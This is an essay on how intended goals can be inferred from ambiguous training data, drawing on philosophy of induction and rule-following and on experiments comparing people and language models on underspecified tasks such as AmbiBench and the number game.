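They also point out that many standard algorithms take a model as a second input besides the data. A model here is a set of hypotheses that someone has chosen for the problem at hand. Once it is fixed, mathematicians can prove that some algorithms use the data better than others. The human standard also takes two inputs, the data and a person's prior. The theorems show that a learner needs some such second input, but they don't determine which one it should use.

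When the rules are not equally probable, Wolpert shows that an algorithm's performance depends on how well its own leanings match P(f). The measure is an inner product, which multiplies the two together rule by rule and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of the designers whose mazes would produce the table above, 80% mean "lines" and 20% mean "yellow lines only". A learner that expects a reward from the red line with probability q will be right with probability

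0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

That is 80% for a learner that always expects the reward and 20% for one that never does. If the designers were evenly split, the answer would be 50% for every value of q, which is the no-free-lunch result again.

People should therefore be good at guessing goals if their prior resembles the range of goals that designers have. It probably does, because designers are people, and few of them want anything grue-like. The theorems don't refute this argument for human inference. But the argument relies only on people's accuracy, and a program given the 80% figure would be just as accurate.

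### Simplicity depends on the language

The main alternative to a human prior is a preference for simple rules, often called Occam's razor. It seems more neutral because it doesn't refer to people. The usual way to make it exact is to measure the simplicity of a rule f by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest computer program for f. A learner can then give each rule a prior proportional to 2^(−K(f)), so each extra bit halves the prior.

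*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that under a prior of this kind, some algorithms beat others. The best ones are computable only in the limit, so a real machine could approach their answers but could not determine whether it had reached them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues similarly, objecting that the no-free-lunch theorems would make general learning futile, whereas experience shows that it works. Wolpert replies that such arguments assume a particular prior and then show that some algorithms suit it.

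The choice of programming language implicitly sets the prior. If "all emeralds are green" takes 10 bits in a language with a built-in term for green, and "all emeralds are grue" takes 30, the prior favours green by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. In a language with a built-in term for grue instead, the lengths and the odds are reversed.

The choice of programming language affects the odds between two rules, and underspecified data can't outweigh that effect, because no amount of such data contains evidence that separates the rules. Defenders of simplicity can cite a standard theorem that limits the effect. A translator of fixed length turns any program in one general-purpose language into a program in another, so K(f) can't differ between the two languages by more than a fixed number of bits. Changing the language therefore changes the odds by a limited factor, which enough evidence will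 outweigh when the data do separate the rules.

In CoinRun, the obvious languages for describing a goal are the agent's and ours. Defining "coin" in pixel values would take a long description, while "move right" doesn't require describing the picture at all. If the intended goal were whichever is simplest in the agent's terms, it would be "move right", and what Langosco and colleagues called goal misgeneralization would count as learning the intended goal.

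Measuring simplicity in English relies on human concepts, so it is hardly an alternative to the human standard. It also doesn't fully explain what people would infer. "Go right" is as short as "get the coin", and anyone who favours the coin is probably wondering why a designer would have drawn one.

### Entrenched words

Goodman thought the difference between "green" and "grue" was that "green" is much better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it, or other words for the same things, in many more past predictions. When two claims fit the past evidence equally well but conflict, the one with the better entrenched words overrides the other. A claim is projectible, or fit to extend to new cases, if it has supporting instances, no counterexamples and some cases still to examine, and if every conflicting claim has been overridden.

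Entrenchment rules out contrived goals such as the two-part one in CoinRun. It doesn't settle the intended goal in the yellow-line maze, because "line" and "yellow" are both ordinary words with long histories. Goodman called such ties "nonprojectible", which fits the earlier suggestion that some training data have no intended goal.

The main objection is that entrenchment reflects a habit but gives no reason to trust it. If people had always said "grue", that word would now be entrenched, and gemologists would expect emeralds to be blue after t. The past failures of grue-like words don't answer this objection. A grue-like word with a switch date of 1 January 2000 would have misled people about every emerald found since, but someone who expects emeralds to change at t can accept all those failures, because they happened before t. Treating them as a guide to what happens after t is another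 induction.

Goodman didn't think anyone could do better. In his view, even the rules of deductive logic are valid only because they more or less match the inferences people accept, and people keep adjusting both until they fit. This answer is unsatisfying for emeralds, because the colour of the next stone doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary. It is more reasonable for goals, because a designer who wants an agent to get the coin thinks in entrenched words herself and makes her training data accordingly.

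### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke found a more radical argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. It concerns what a person means by a word, which is closer to the question of what a designer intends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains it with an example from arithmetic.

Suppose Jones has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" Jones has always meant *quus*, where

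x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If so, Jones should have answered 5 to match what he meant. The sceptic grants that 125 is the sum of the two numbers, but challenges Jones to name a fact about himself that makes it true that he meant plus. His past answers fit both functions. His dispositions to answer don't help, because they cover only finitely many sums and include dispositions to make mistakes. A special mental state of meaning addition would have to determine infinitely many answers, even though his mind is finite. The sceptic concludes that there is no such fact.

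Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that conclusion but keeps the ordinary practice of saying what people mean. Others may say that Jones means plus if he answers as they would in enough cases. A Robinson Crusoe alone since birth has nobody to agree with, so whatever seems right to him is right, and calling it "right" is pointless. Kripke presented the argument as it struck him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that he endorsed neither the sceptical argument nor the solution.

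If the solution is correct, it removes the main competitor to the human standard, the designer's private intention. No fact in her head would make "get the coin" her goal instead of some quus-like alternative, so there would be no private intention for people's agreement to conflict with. Their agreement would be the only basis for deciding what her goal was.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that a community is no better off than Crusoe. Its members' combined dispositions are still finite, so they also fit a quus-like function that differs from addition beyond the largest sum any of them could do. And if whatever seems right to Crusoe is right, the same goes for whatever seems right to the community. Blackburn thought Crusoe could follow a rule by comparing what he does now with what he did before. If that is possible, a designer's goal doesn't depend on other people's agreement,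 and the human standard needs another defence.

### Tests that start from human priors

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet accepts that no learner is good at everything and considers what this means for testing. He argues that a high score on a task reveals little about a system's intelligence, because its builders can raise the score with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training data. He proposes measuring how efficiently the system acquires new skills, given what it started with and what it has experienced. To compare a system with people, a tester should therefore state which priors the test relies on and restrict them to ones people have almost from birth, such as that objects hold together, that agents have goals, and some basic counting and geometry.

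This argument is about fair comparison. A test is hard to interpret if some test-takers lack the priors it relies on, but that doesn't imply that human priors are correct. Chollet's own test consists of grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of a transformation and applies it to a new grid. Many transformations fit the examples, so a puzzle has a single correct answer only because its author had one in mind and expected solvers to share the priors needed to find it.

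In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) argue that when people and AI systems work in teams, a model's output should match human concepts even if the model reaches it by a different process. They think people generalize well from a few examples because evolution and experience have given them strong common-sense priors. They judge models "relative to human generalisation abilities". A model undergeneralizes if a small change in the input causes it to make mistakes, and overgeneralizes if it ignores differences that matter.

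They accept that people are fallible, and they count stereotyping as a human form of overgeneralization. They also warn that people's intentions may be poorly formed and may change, even in response to what an AI tells them. In one of their examples, a model identifies a tumour as type 1 when the doctor diagnoses type 3. They want ways to explain and repair such mismatches, but nobody can tell from a mismatch alone whether the model's or the doctor's diagnosis should be revised.

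### Predicting the world and recovering a meaning

The tumour's type doesn't depend on what the doctor or the model concludes, and a biopsy may reveal it. When the target is a fact about the world, human inference is one bias among others, and a model with a better record should override it. Christiano's forecasting example is similar, because events will show whether a person's forecasts were accurate.

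If the labels used to train the model to recognize tumours came from pathologists who consistently mistook one rare type for another, "identify the type of tumour" and "reproduce the pathologists' labels" would fit the training data equally well. A biopsy couldn't settle which goal was intended, because that depends on what the people who collected the labels wanted the model to learn. Most people would say they wanted it to identify the type of tumour.

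The plus and quus story separates the same two questions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which 125 is correct. It is the sum of 68 and 57, regardless of what anyone thinks, and it is the right answer to Jones's question if he uses "+" to mean addition. A community may help determine what "+" means, but this doesn't change the sum of the two numbers. Likewise, people's inferences can help determine what a model is supposed to find out about a tumour, but the right answer then depends on the tumour itself.

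A model can therefore fully meet the human standard while spotting cancers that no doctor would. This limits the no-free-lunch objection, because the human prior determines only the goal, and the model can use better priors to pursue it.

Even when the target is a meaning, human inference might only be good evidence of what the designer meant. In that case, a program trained on thousands of designers' later explanations of what they wanted might guess a new designer's goal better than strangers could. If she said the program's guess was right, nobody would insist that the strangers had been right about what she meant.

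Human inference can help make an answer correct only if the target is what the data convey, as with the driver told to turn left. No program will discover that "left" conveys right, though one may predict English speakers' reactions better than any of them could. The philosopher Paul Horwich held that a person means by a word whatever it means in their linguistic community.

The case for a public meaning is weaker for training data than for words, because no dictionary defines a set of a hundred mazes with yellow lines in them. But people share habits of teaching by example. In the dog-training studies, for instance, they used rewards to show which actions were correct. The better established such habits are, the more sense it makes to say that the data have a public meaning.

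### A designer with a date in mind

Grue-like goals are rare, but some people do have them. Imagine a designer who trains a delivery robot on warehouse records from January to June, in which every parcel goes to dock A. Her lease on dock A ends on 30 June, so her goal is "dock A until the end of June, then dock B". The records don't mention the lease, and anyone who looked at them would infer "dock A". On 1 July the robot still takes parcels to dock A.

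The philosopher Crispin Wright would side with the designer. He argued, against Kripke's sceptic, that intentions are general by nature and that people normally know their own without inferring them. For example, a landowner who intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses has an intention that covers trespassers the landowner has never thought about. If Wright is correct, the designer knows that she wanted dock B in July, and other people's inferences can't override that, however many of them agree.

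But the robot hasn't drawn a bad conclusion from its records. Going to dock B would have been luck, since nothing in the records suggested it. The human standard is a sensible way to judge how well the robot learned from what it had, but whether the designer got what she wanted depends on what she intended.

The case is a stronger objection to the idea that human inference is good evidence of what designers want. That idea may hold for designers in general, but it fails for unusual ones, and people who see only the training data can't tell which designers are unusual.

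### Inferences people would take back

People sometimes draw a conclusion and then reject it when they think again. Suppose a firm trains a program on its past decisions to shortlist engineers. Everyone the firm accepted was a man with an engineering degree, and everyone it rejected was a woman without one. "Choose people with degrees" and "choose men" fit these decisions equally well. The next applicant is a woman with a degree. Some people might hesitate over her at first, then decide on reflection that her sex is irrelevant.

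If first reactions set the standard, people's prejudices become part of the intended goal. Using considered judgements avoids this, and Goodman's account of logic suggests how to reach them. Someone who hesitated would ask what general rule could justify the hesitation, find that she didn't accept any such rule, and drop the judgement. John Rawls later called this mutual adjustment of rules and judgements reflective equilibrium. It also partly answers Blackburn, because a community can discover through reflection that what seemed right to it was wrong. He could still reply that whatever seems right after reflection then counts as right.

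Reflection can also change the question people are answering. Noticing that the degree alone would explain every decision improves their reading of the records, but objecting that discrimination is unfair brings in something the records don't contain. If the firm's managers did select for men and wanted to continue, people who ruled that out because it is unfair would be wrong about the managers' goal, though right about how the program should behave.

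A defender of the human standard could allow only reflection that improves people's reading of the evidence. But people who looked harder at the records might conclude that the managers had probably been choosing men. The intended goal would then be to choose men, which nobody ought to train a program to do.

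## Experiments with ambiguous sentences given to people and language models

A person and a language model can read the same sentences, which avoids most of the doubt about whether they have the same data. For *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) built AmbiBench, a set of six small classification tasks, and gave it to both people and models. The models date from the GPT-3 era and current ones are far more capable, so the scores are out of date. The design still matters because what AmbiBench measures is easily mistaken for agreement with people.

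### Two features in every sentence

Each of the six tasks is to label sentences X or Y according to one feature, such as whether the sentence mentions an animal. The sentences also vary in a second feature, which determines the labels in another task, so the tasks form three pairs.

| Example sentence | One feature | The other feature |
|---|---|---|
| The bear is in the museum. | Human or animal | Indoors or outdoors |
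| She is in the museum with the rabbi. | He or she | Religious or secular leader |
| Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio. | Proper or common noun | Negated or affirmed |

In the first experiment, a prompt has two labelled sentences and a third to label. The labelled sentences differ in both features, so either feature could explain the labels. The third sentence combines the features differently, so the label chosen for it indicates which feature the person or model used.

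One of the prompts gives "The student was not in the hotel lobby" the label X and "Lebron James is in the theatre" the label Y. The sentence to label is "Christopher Nolan could not be in the house", which has a negation like the first example and a proper noun like the second. The answer is therefore X if the label depends on negation and Y if it depends on proper nouns. The answer key gives Y only because the program that wrote the prompt had picked proper nouns at random as the intended feature.

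An instruction before the sentences either names the feature or has the words "category withheld" in place of the name. Each model answered 720 prompts with each version of the instruction, while 51 people answered with the category withheld and 33 with it stated. Tamkin and colleagues recruited a new person for every prompt, so that nobody could learn from one prompt to the next, and had people type their answers instead of choosing from a list. People also got a few extra lines telling them to continue the pattern, so their prompts closely but not exactly matched the models' prompts.

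When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes in five of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models trained with human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did almost as well. Smaller models with similar training did poorly, and so did davinci, a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters but no such training. Good performance seems to have required both size and feedback training. But a stated rule leaves little to infer, so only the other version of the prompt is relevant to the human standard.

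### Why the average is always 50%

When the category was withheld, people and many of the models scored about 50%. Some models scored lower because they gave answers such as Z. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the 50% to understanding the format and choosing between X and Y at random. That may be what happened in most of the tasks, but people with strong preferences would also have averaged 50%.

The no-free-lunch result applies again here because the program picks each feature equally often. If a fraction q of people label the third sentence by negation and the rest by proper nouns, their average score is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ for any q.

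| How someone labels the third sentence | Score when negation is hidden | Score when proper nouns are hidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always by negation | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| By each feature half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always by proper nouns | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Accuracy on AmbiBench therefore measures how often a person or model recovers a choice that the experimenters made at random and hid. The human standard depends on q, the share of people who go by each feature. A model generalizes as people do if its q is close to theirs, regardless of the answer key.

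### The cost of noticing "not"

Human preferences showed up in one case, where negation was the hidden feature and people scored 100% without being told to look for it. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people, unlike the models, have an inductive bias that makes negation especially salient.

The paper does not discuss how this bias should have affected the other task in the pair. Prompts from the negation and proper-noun tasks look alike, since only the hidden answer differs, so anyone who always goes by negation will get every proper-noun prompt wrong. If people did always go by negation, as the 100% result suggests, their expected score on the proper-noun task was 0%.

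The overall human score is consistent with that. People who scored 100% on negation and 50% on the other five tasks would have averaged 58%. If they had instead scored 0% on proper nouns, the average would have been 50%. But with only 51 answers, the sampling error is about 7 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 58% from 50%.

The 100% figure is good evidence that people tend to go by negation but poor evidence that everyone does, because 51 people spread over six tasks is only eight or nine per task. If people had no preference, all eight people in a task would go by negation once in 256 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation even across six tasks. But if only 69% of people favoured negation, all eight would still go by it about one time in twenty.

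The wording of the instruction can't easily account for a score of 100%, because Tamkin and colleagues assigned the letters at random. The instruction calls for an X if the sentence "contains a" something. In the prompt about the student and Lebron James, the X sentence contains a negation and no proper noun, so the wording favours negation. Swapping the letters would make the same wording favour proper nouns, because the X sentence would then contain a proper noun and no negation.

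A simpler explanation is that people matched the new sentence to whichever example looked more like it. "Christopher Nolan could not be in the house" shares the word "not" with the sentence about the student, but only capital letters with "Lebron James". If this guess is right, people relied on the kind of surface resemblance that researchers usually call a shortcut when a network uses it.

The two measures would rank models differently on the proper-noun task. A model that scored 50% would have beaten people at recovering the hidden feature, but by the human standard it would have misgeneralized half the time. A model that scored 0% would have generalized correctly by that standard.

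### Twenty examples

In the second experiment, 96 people, 16 for each feature, labelled twenty sentences one after another. They saw the right answer after each guess but were never told the category. Each model completed 720 such sequences. This time the two features varied independently, so the answers gradually revealed which feature determined the right label.

They did so quickly, because each sentence after the first has an even chance of separating the two features. After five labelled sentences, only one sequence in 16 still fits both features, and after nineteen, only about one in 262,000 does.

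Tamkin and colleagues compared people and models with a "Bayesian oracle", an ideal learner that guesses at random until the labels separate the two features and makes no mistakes afterwards. Every model fell well short of it. The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than people, who scored about the same as two models without feedback training, Jurassic-1 Jumbo and curie. Model size did not reliably predict performance, since curie, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the much larger davinci.

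The volunteers seem to have taken the task seriously, since most spent four to eight minutes on it and many left thoughtful comments. Tamkin and colleagues still warn against calling the best model superhuman, because the volunteers are a sample from one group of people and may have become tired or distracted. The oracle also has an advantage over both people and models because it considers only the two features that matter. Someone who doesn't know what to look for may also consider the sentence's length or the type of building.

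*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes a problem's ambiguity, which depends on which solutions meet its stated requirements, from the uncertainty of a model trying to solve it. Most AmbiBench sequences stop being ambiguous between the two features within a few sentences, so this experiment has less to do with priors than it seems. A person who still gives wrong answers at the fifteenth sentence has usually missed something already in the data.

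Nobody would want to define the intended rule by those mistakes, so a defender of the human standard has to define it by what people conclude after taking in the evidence. This already moves the standard somewhat away from ordinary people's answers and towards those of an idealized judge.

After all twenty examples, Tamkin and colleagues asked the two best models to name the withheld category. The models had labelled the sentences well and could sometimes name religious leaders or proper nouns, but they struggled to name the other four features. If people show a similar gap, asking them to state a goal could give a different answer from watching what they choose in a new case. AmbiBench recorded only the labels people typed, so it did not test this.

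### Training a model on ambiguity

The success of text-davinci-002 was surprising because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, not specifically to resolve ambiguity. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that its training data happened to include unclear instructions with examples, and that it had learned from these to use examples to work out the task. They tested this by fine-tuning davinci (training it a little further on new data).

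The researchers fine-tuned a model on 272 prompts from four of the tasks, each with 4 to 20 labelled sentences in which both features varied. They then tested it on the remaining pair of tasks, and repeated the process with each pair held out. The fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 on features absent from its fine-tuning data, and appeared to outperform it over the first eight sentences. A control model fine-tuned on the same kinds of sentences, but with only one feature varying (for example, both people and animals but always indoors), did not improve at all.

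The control saw the same sentence patterns and letters, so familiarity with the format can't explain the gain. The model improved because it practiced with two possible explanations and evidence that separates them. But the program picked the hidden feature at random in this training too. The model therefore got better at using evidence, but the data couldn't have taught it which feature people find more natural when the evidence fits both explanations.

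In a more practical example, Tamkin and colleagues showed text-davinci-002 two requests to create online storage for people with Japanese names, each with a sample command that placed the storage in a Japanese data centre. They then requested storage for someone with an American, Greek or Indian name. The model sometimes kept the Japanese location, but it also chose other locations, far more often for American names than for Greek or Indian ones. After one further example with a name of the same origin, it kept the Japanese location almost every time.

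Tamkin and colleagues treat keeping the location as correct, reasoning that a person's name should not affect the result. Many people would agree, but others might think the two examples show storage placed near its user. The experimenters did not choose the rule at random in this case, so they could have used people's reading of the examples as the standard, but they did not ask anyone how they read them.

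### Which feature does the model go by?

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave a model examples that fit two features equally well, without secretly choosing one as correct, and counted how often it used each. In one case, positive film reviews are labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews are labelled 0. The labels could depend on sentiment or topic, so the tests include positive restaurant reviews, which would be labelled 1 by sentiment and 0 by topic.

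Their measure is called h-accuracy. Let f(x) be the label the model gives to a test sentence x, let h(x) be the label that a particular feature would give it, and let D be the set of test sentences. Then

h-accuracy = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[f(x) = h(x)],

where |D| is the number of test sentences, the sum runs over all of them, and the term after Σ is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. With 1,200 tests, a model that follows sentiment in 900 has an h-accuracy of 75% for sentiment and 25% for topic. The two always add up to 100%, because the features disagree on every test. Despite its name, h-accuracy doesn't assume that either feature is correct. It corresponds to q in the AmbiBench calculation and is the quantity one would want to measure in people.

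Si and colleagues used real text instead of sentences from a template. Each prompt had 16 examples, eight for each label, and they averaged the results over three random sets of examples. They tested davinci and text-davinci-002 in January 2023. They compared each dataset's usual label, which they called the default feature, with alternatives such as length, topic, capital letters or the final punctuation mark. The table shows the average h-accuracy for the default feature.

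| Material | Usual label | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and restaurant reviews | Positive or negative | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Pairs of sentences | Whether the first implies the second | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Passages with a question | Whether the answer is yes | 38.2% | 73.4% |
| Online comments | Whether the comment is toxic | 45.8% | 45.9% |

In most comparisons, both models went by sentiment far more often than by the alternative feature. When the alternative was whether a review ended in an exclamation mark or a full stop, davinci went by sentiment 98.3% of the time. When it was whether the review was about a film or a restaurant, davinci went by sentiment only 56.1% of the time, compared with 92.4% for text-davinci-002.

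The models differed most on the sentence pairs and the questions, where davinci leaned towards the alternatives and text-davinci-002 towards the usual labels. OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, and Si and colleagues suggest that this may have exposed it to similar tasks. The two models also had different pretraining data, so tuning may not fully explain the difference.

The study can't show whether instruction tuning made the model generalize more like people, because it had no human participants and the usual label was only a convention. When the alternative feature was genre, such as government documents against fiction, davinci went by genre 88.5% of the time. People who read eight sentence pairs from government documents and eight from novels might well notice the genre before they noticed that one sentence implied the other. If so, instruction tuning made text-davinci-002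 generalize less like people than davinci did, even though the change looks like an improvement. Si and colleagues point out that a user could have meant either feature.

### Changing a model's preference

Si and colleagues also tried four changes to the prompt to steer the models towards a chosen feature. They replaced 1 and 0 with meaningful words such as "short" and "long", added an instruction, added an explanation after each example, or swapped half the examples for ones that fit only the chosen feature. The table shows the average starting score for the chosen feature and the change in percentage points. The columns for the usual label leave out the reviews, where both models already preferred sentiment.

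| Change to the prompt | Usual label, davinci | Usual label, text-davinci-002 | Alternative, davinci | Alternative, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Examples that separate the features | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

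Instructions barely helped davinci, which OpenAI had not trained to follow them. Every method helped text-davinci-002 on average, but a strong existing preference was hard to change.

The last row is the most surprising. With eight examples that fit only the chosen feature, the data are no longer underspecified, and a Bayesian learner should abandon the other feature unless its prior is extreme. Yet text-davinci-002 averaged only about 52% when the chosen feature was the alternative. In the reviews where the chosen feature was the final punctuation mark, half the examples contradicted sentiment, and the model still went by sentiment 98% of the time. This is a mistake under any standard that requires a rule to fit the data, not just the human standard.

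Label words could affect the model's choice of feature far more than examples did. In one set of questions, the alternative feature was whether the question used a form of "be" or a form of "do". Examples that separated the features raised the model's use of the alternative feature from 20.3% to 31.1%. Putting "Question word?" before each label and using "be" and "do" as the labels raised it to 99.9%. Si and colleagues think such results suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognizing a familiar task, instead of learning the relation between sentences and labels from scratch.

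People would find those label words helpful too. If training data are messages, as the dog-training studies suggest, then the label names are part of the message, and a designer who writes "short" and "long" has nearly stated the goal. Much of the ambiguity that researchers study in text prompts exists only because they replaced such words with X, Y, 0 and 1.

### What newer studies count as correct

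No one seems to have published a rerun of either experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether current models share people's apparent preference for negation. Recent studies give models other ambiguous tasks, but many still score the models against an answer the researchers chose.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a prompt with two examples, in which the right choice from 2 and 5 is 2, and from 4 and 3 is 4. Both examples fit "choose the first number" and "choose the even number". The researchers intended the second rule, and the model scored 0%. When they reversed the second pair, so that the right choice from 3 and 4 was 4, the model scored 94%. They also found that the ambiguous examples weakened the signals inside the model for choosing the even number and triggered those for choosing the first.

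The paper counts the 0% as a failure caused by ambiguity. But many people would probably read the original examples as "choose the first number", which would make the model right by the human standard. The corrected examples are still ambiguous, since 2 and 4 are also powers of two. They seem clear because hardly anyone would think of that rule first.

Hidden choices also appear in more realistic tests. *Ambig-DS* (2026) gives data-science agents tasks that lack important details, then scores the agents against the choices made in the original benchmarks. Agents can't ask questions in the main ambiguous condition, and the paper acknowledges that a low score may mean either that an agent missed the ambiguity or that it noticed and picked an option without comment. The second explanation is plausible because *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognize an ambiguous question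 but rarely ask for clarification, although it studied unclear questions rather than unclear tasks like those in AmbiBench. AmbiBench and the experiments by Si and colleagues also hide information by forcing a choice between two labels, so someone who is certain of X gives the same answer as someone who barely leans towards it.

Two studies score a preference for simple hypotheses in opposite ways, and neither scoring rule depends on what people would say. *HypoSpace* (2025), which treats the preference as a fault, asks models for all the hypotheses that fit some evidence and finds that many of them produce too many simple ones. In one set of results, Claude Opus 4 found 71% of the simple hypotheses and 36% of the complex ones. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) treats simpler hypotheses as better, and criticizes models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, for often giving valid explanations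 that are not the simplest. People may favor simple rules less firmly than models do. In an example from a number task in *CogGym* (2026), three recent models all commit to one compact rule while people hedge.

Some researchers measure agreement with people directly. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, adapted an earlier experiment in which people learned the meaning of a made-up adjective such as "wudsy". People saw sets of shapes, picked out the wudsy ones and then saw the correct answers. The hidden rule might be "blue", "blue or small, but not both", or "the same shape as a yellow object". The researchers turned the shapes into text and first tested whether language models could learn the rules. They then separately measured how well the models' answers fitted people's answers, and found the fit at least as good as that of the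 best earlier models of human behaviour on the task, which were Bayesian.

A model could do well on the first question and badly on the second, for instance by learning every rule faster than people do. Only the second bears on the human standard, and answering it requires knowing roughly how closely people agree with one another. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) makes this comparison for everyday reasoning problems. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and prompt format, gemma-4-12b's answers correlated with individual people's answers as strongly as people's answers correlated with one another. If AmbiBench were scored this way, a model would get credit for labelling "Christopher Nolan could not be in the house" by its negation if people did the same, even when the answer key is based on proper nouns.

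## Experiments with number sets and grid puzzles given to people and models

AmbiBench has only two labels, and a fuller comparison would cover many new cases at once. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, 2025) recommend comparing people and neural networks on their errors, uncertainty and the rules they can put into words, as well as on accuracy. Number puzzles suit the study of uncertainty, and researchers have used grid puzzles to collect many stated rules.

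### The size principle

*Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (Tenenbaum, 1999) describes a game in which a short computer program accepts some numbers and rejects the rest. It might accept odd numbers, numbers between 30 and 45, or powers of 3. The player sees a few numbers that the program accepts and judges which others it would accept.

Suppose the program works on the numbers from 1 to 100 and accepts 16, 8, 2 and 64. All four are even, and all four are powers of two. If someone had drawn them at random from the even numbers, it would be a strange coincidence that they were all powers of two. The size principle expresses this in numbers. If a concept h contains |h| numbers, each has a 1/|h| chance of being drawn, so the probability of n examples X is

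P(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

if h contains them all, and 0 if it doesn't. There are 50 even numbers and six powers of two (leaving out 1). The examples therefore favour powers of two by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1, before the player takes any prior into account.

| Concept | Numbers in it | Odds against "even numbers" after 16 | After 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 2 to 64 | 63 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 |
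| Powers of two | 6 | 8 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 10 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |
| 2, 8, 16 and 64 only | 4 | 12.5 to 1 | 24,400 to 1 |

The last two rows show why the size principle must be combined with a prior. By itself, it favours whichever concept fits the examples most tightly, even one as contrived as Goodman's "grue". People reject "powers of two except 32" because it seems implausible from the start. A prior that favours "powers of two" by a little over 2 to 1 is enough to reverse the odds.

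The principle also assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the concept. This holds in the version of the game in the University of Edinburgh's *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 9*, where someone thinks of a concept and draws examples from it at random. If someone instead picked four numbers without regard to the concept, and the program happened to accept them all, "even numbers" and "powers of two" would both predict those acceptances with certainty, so the examples wouldn't favour either.

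How the researchers chose the examples also matters in the yellow-line mazes. Suppose the mazes could have contained objects of five shapes in five colours. "Lines" covers five kinds of object and "yellow lines" only one, so a hundred independent draws that all gave yellow lines would favour "yellow lines" by 5¹⁰⁰ to 1. But the researchers chose the object only once, as with the coin in CoinRun, so the examples favour "yellow lines" by at most 5 to 1.

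### Adding up the possibilities

After one example, many concepts are still plausible. Tenenbaum's model doesn't choose among them. To predict whether the program will accept a new number y, it adds up the probabilities of all the concepts that contain y:

P(y | X) = Σ P(h | X), summed over every h that contains y.

In an invented example, suppose that after seeing 16 a player gives 40% probability to "numbers from 10 to 20", 30% to "even numbers" and 30% to "powers of two". The player should be 70% sure that 18 belongs to the set, 60% sure that 32 does and 40% sure that 17 does. If the player considered more ranges, numbers close to 16 would score well because many ranges contain them, and the player would seem to be judging by similarity. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, "powers of two", which covers few numbers, has nearly all the probability, so the player seems to be following a rule. Tenenbaum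 argued that both patterns are special cases of a single Bayesian process.

A player who acted only on the most probable concept would accept 18 and reject 32. The number game can test which of the two methods describes people better.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared people with o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The human answers came from a public dataset that Bigelow and Piantadosi released in 2016, in which at least nine people judged each number. The dataset has 255 sets of one to four examples, drawn from 79 concepts such as "2ⁿ + 1". Bazigaran and Sohn gave o1-mini the same sets, asked about every number from 1 to 100, and averaged its yes-or-no answers over ten trials.

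They then fitted several versions of the Bayesian model to both sets of answers. The table shows the average distance between each version's predictions and the answers, where 0 means identical and 1 is the maximum.

| Version of the model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with equal prior weight on rules and ranges | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Baseline with its settings fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
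| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable concept | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Uses only the concept with the highest likelihood, ignoring priors | 0.66 | 0.42 |

People's answers were much closer to the versions that add up many concepts than to the version that uses only the most probable one. This supports the earlier suggestion to ask people about the disambiguating test itself. It doesn't show that each person weighs many concepts, because the group averages could look the same if each person had settled on one concept and those concepts varied between people. Dropping the size principle made little difference to the fit, so these data are only weak evidence that people use it.

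People and o1-mini differed most after a single example. Shown only 10, for example, people also accepted nearby numbers and some that followed a rule, such as multiples of 5. The model seldom accepted any number except the one it had seen. The last row of the table suggests why. The list of concepts includes every range between 1 and 100, even a range of one number. After 16, the range that contains only 16 has a likelihood of 1, compared with 1/6 for powers of two, so a learner that ignored priors would accept only 16. With four examples, o1-mini's answers were about as close to the baseline as people's.

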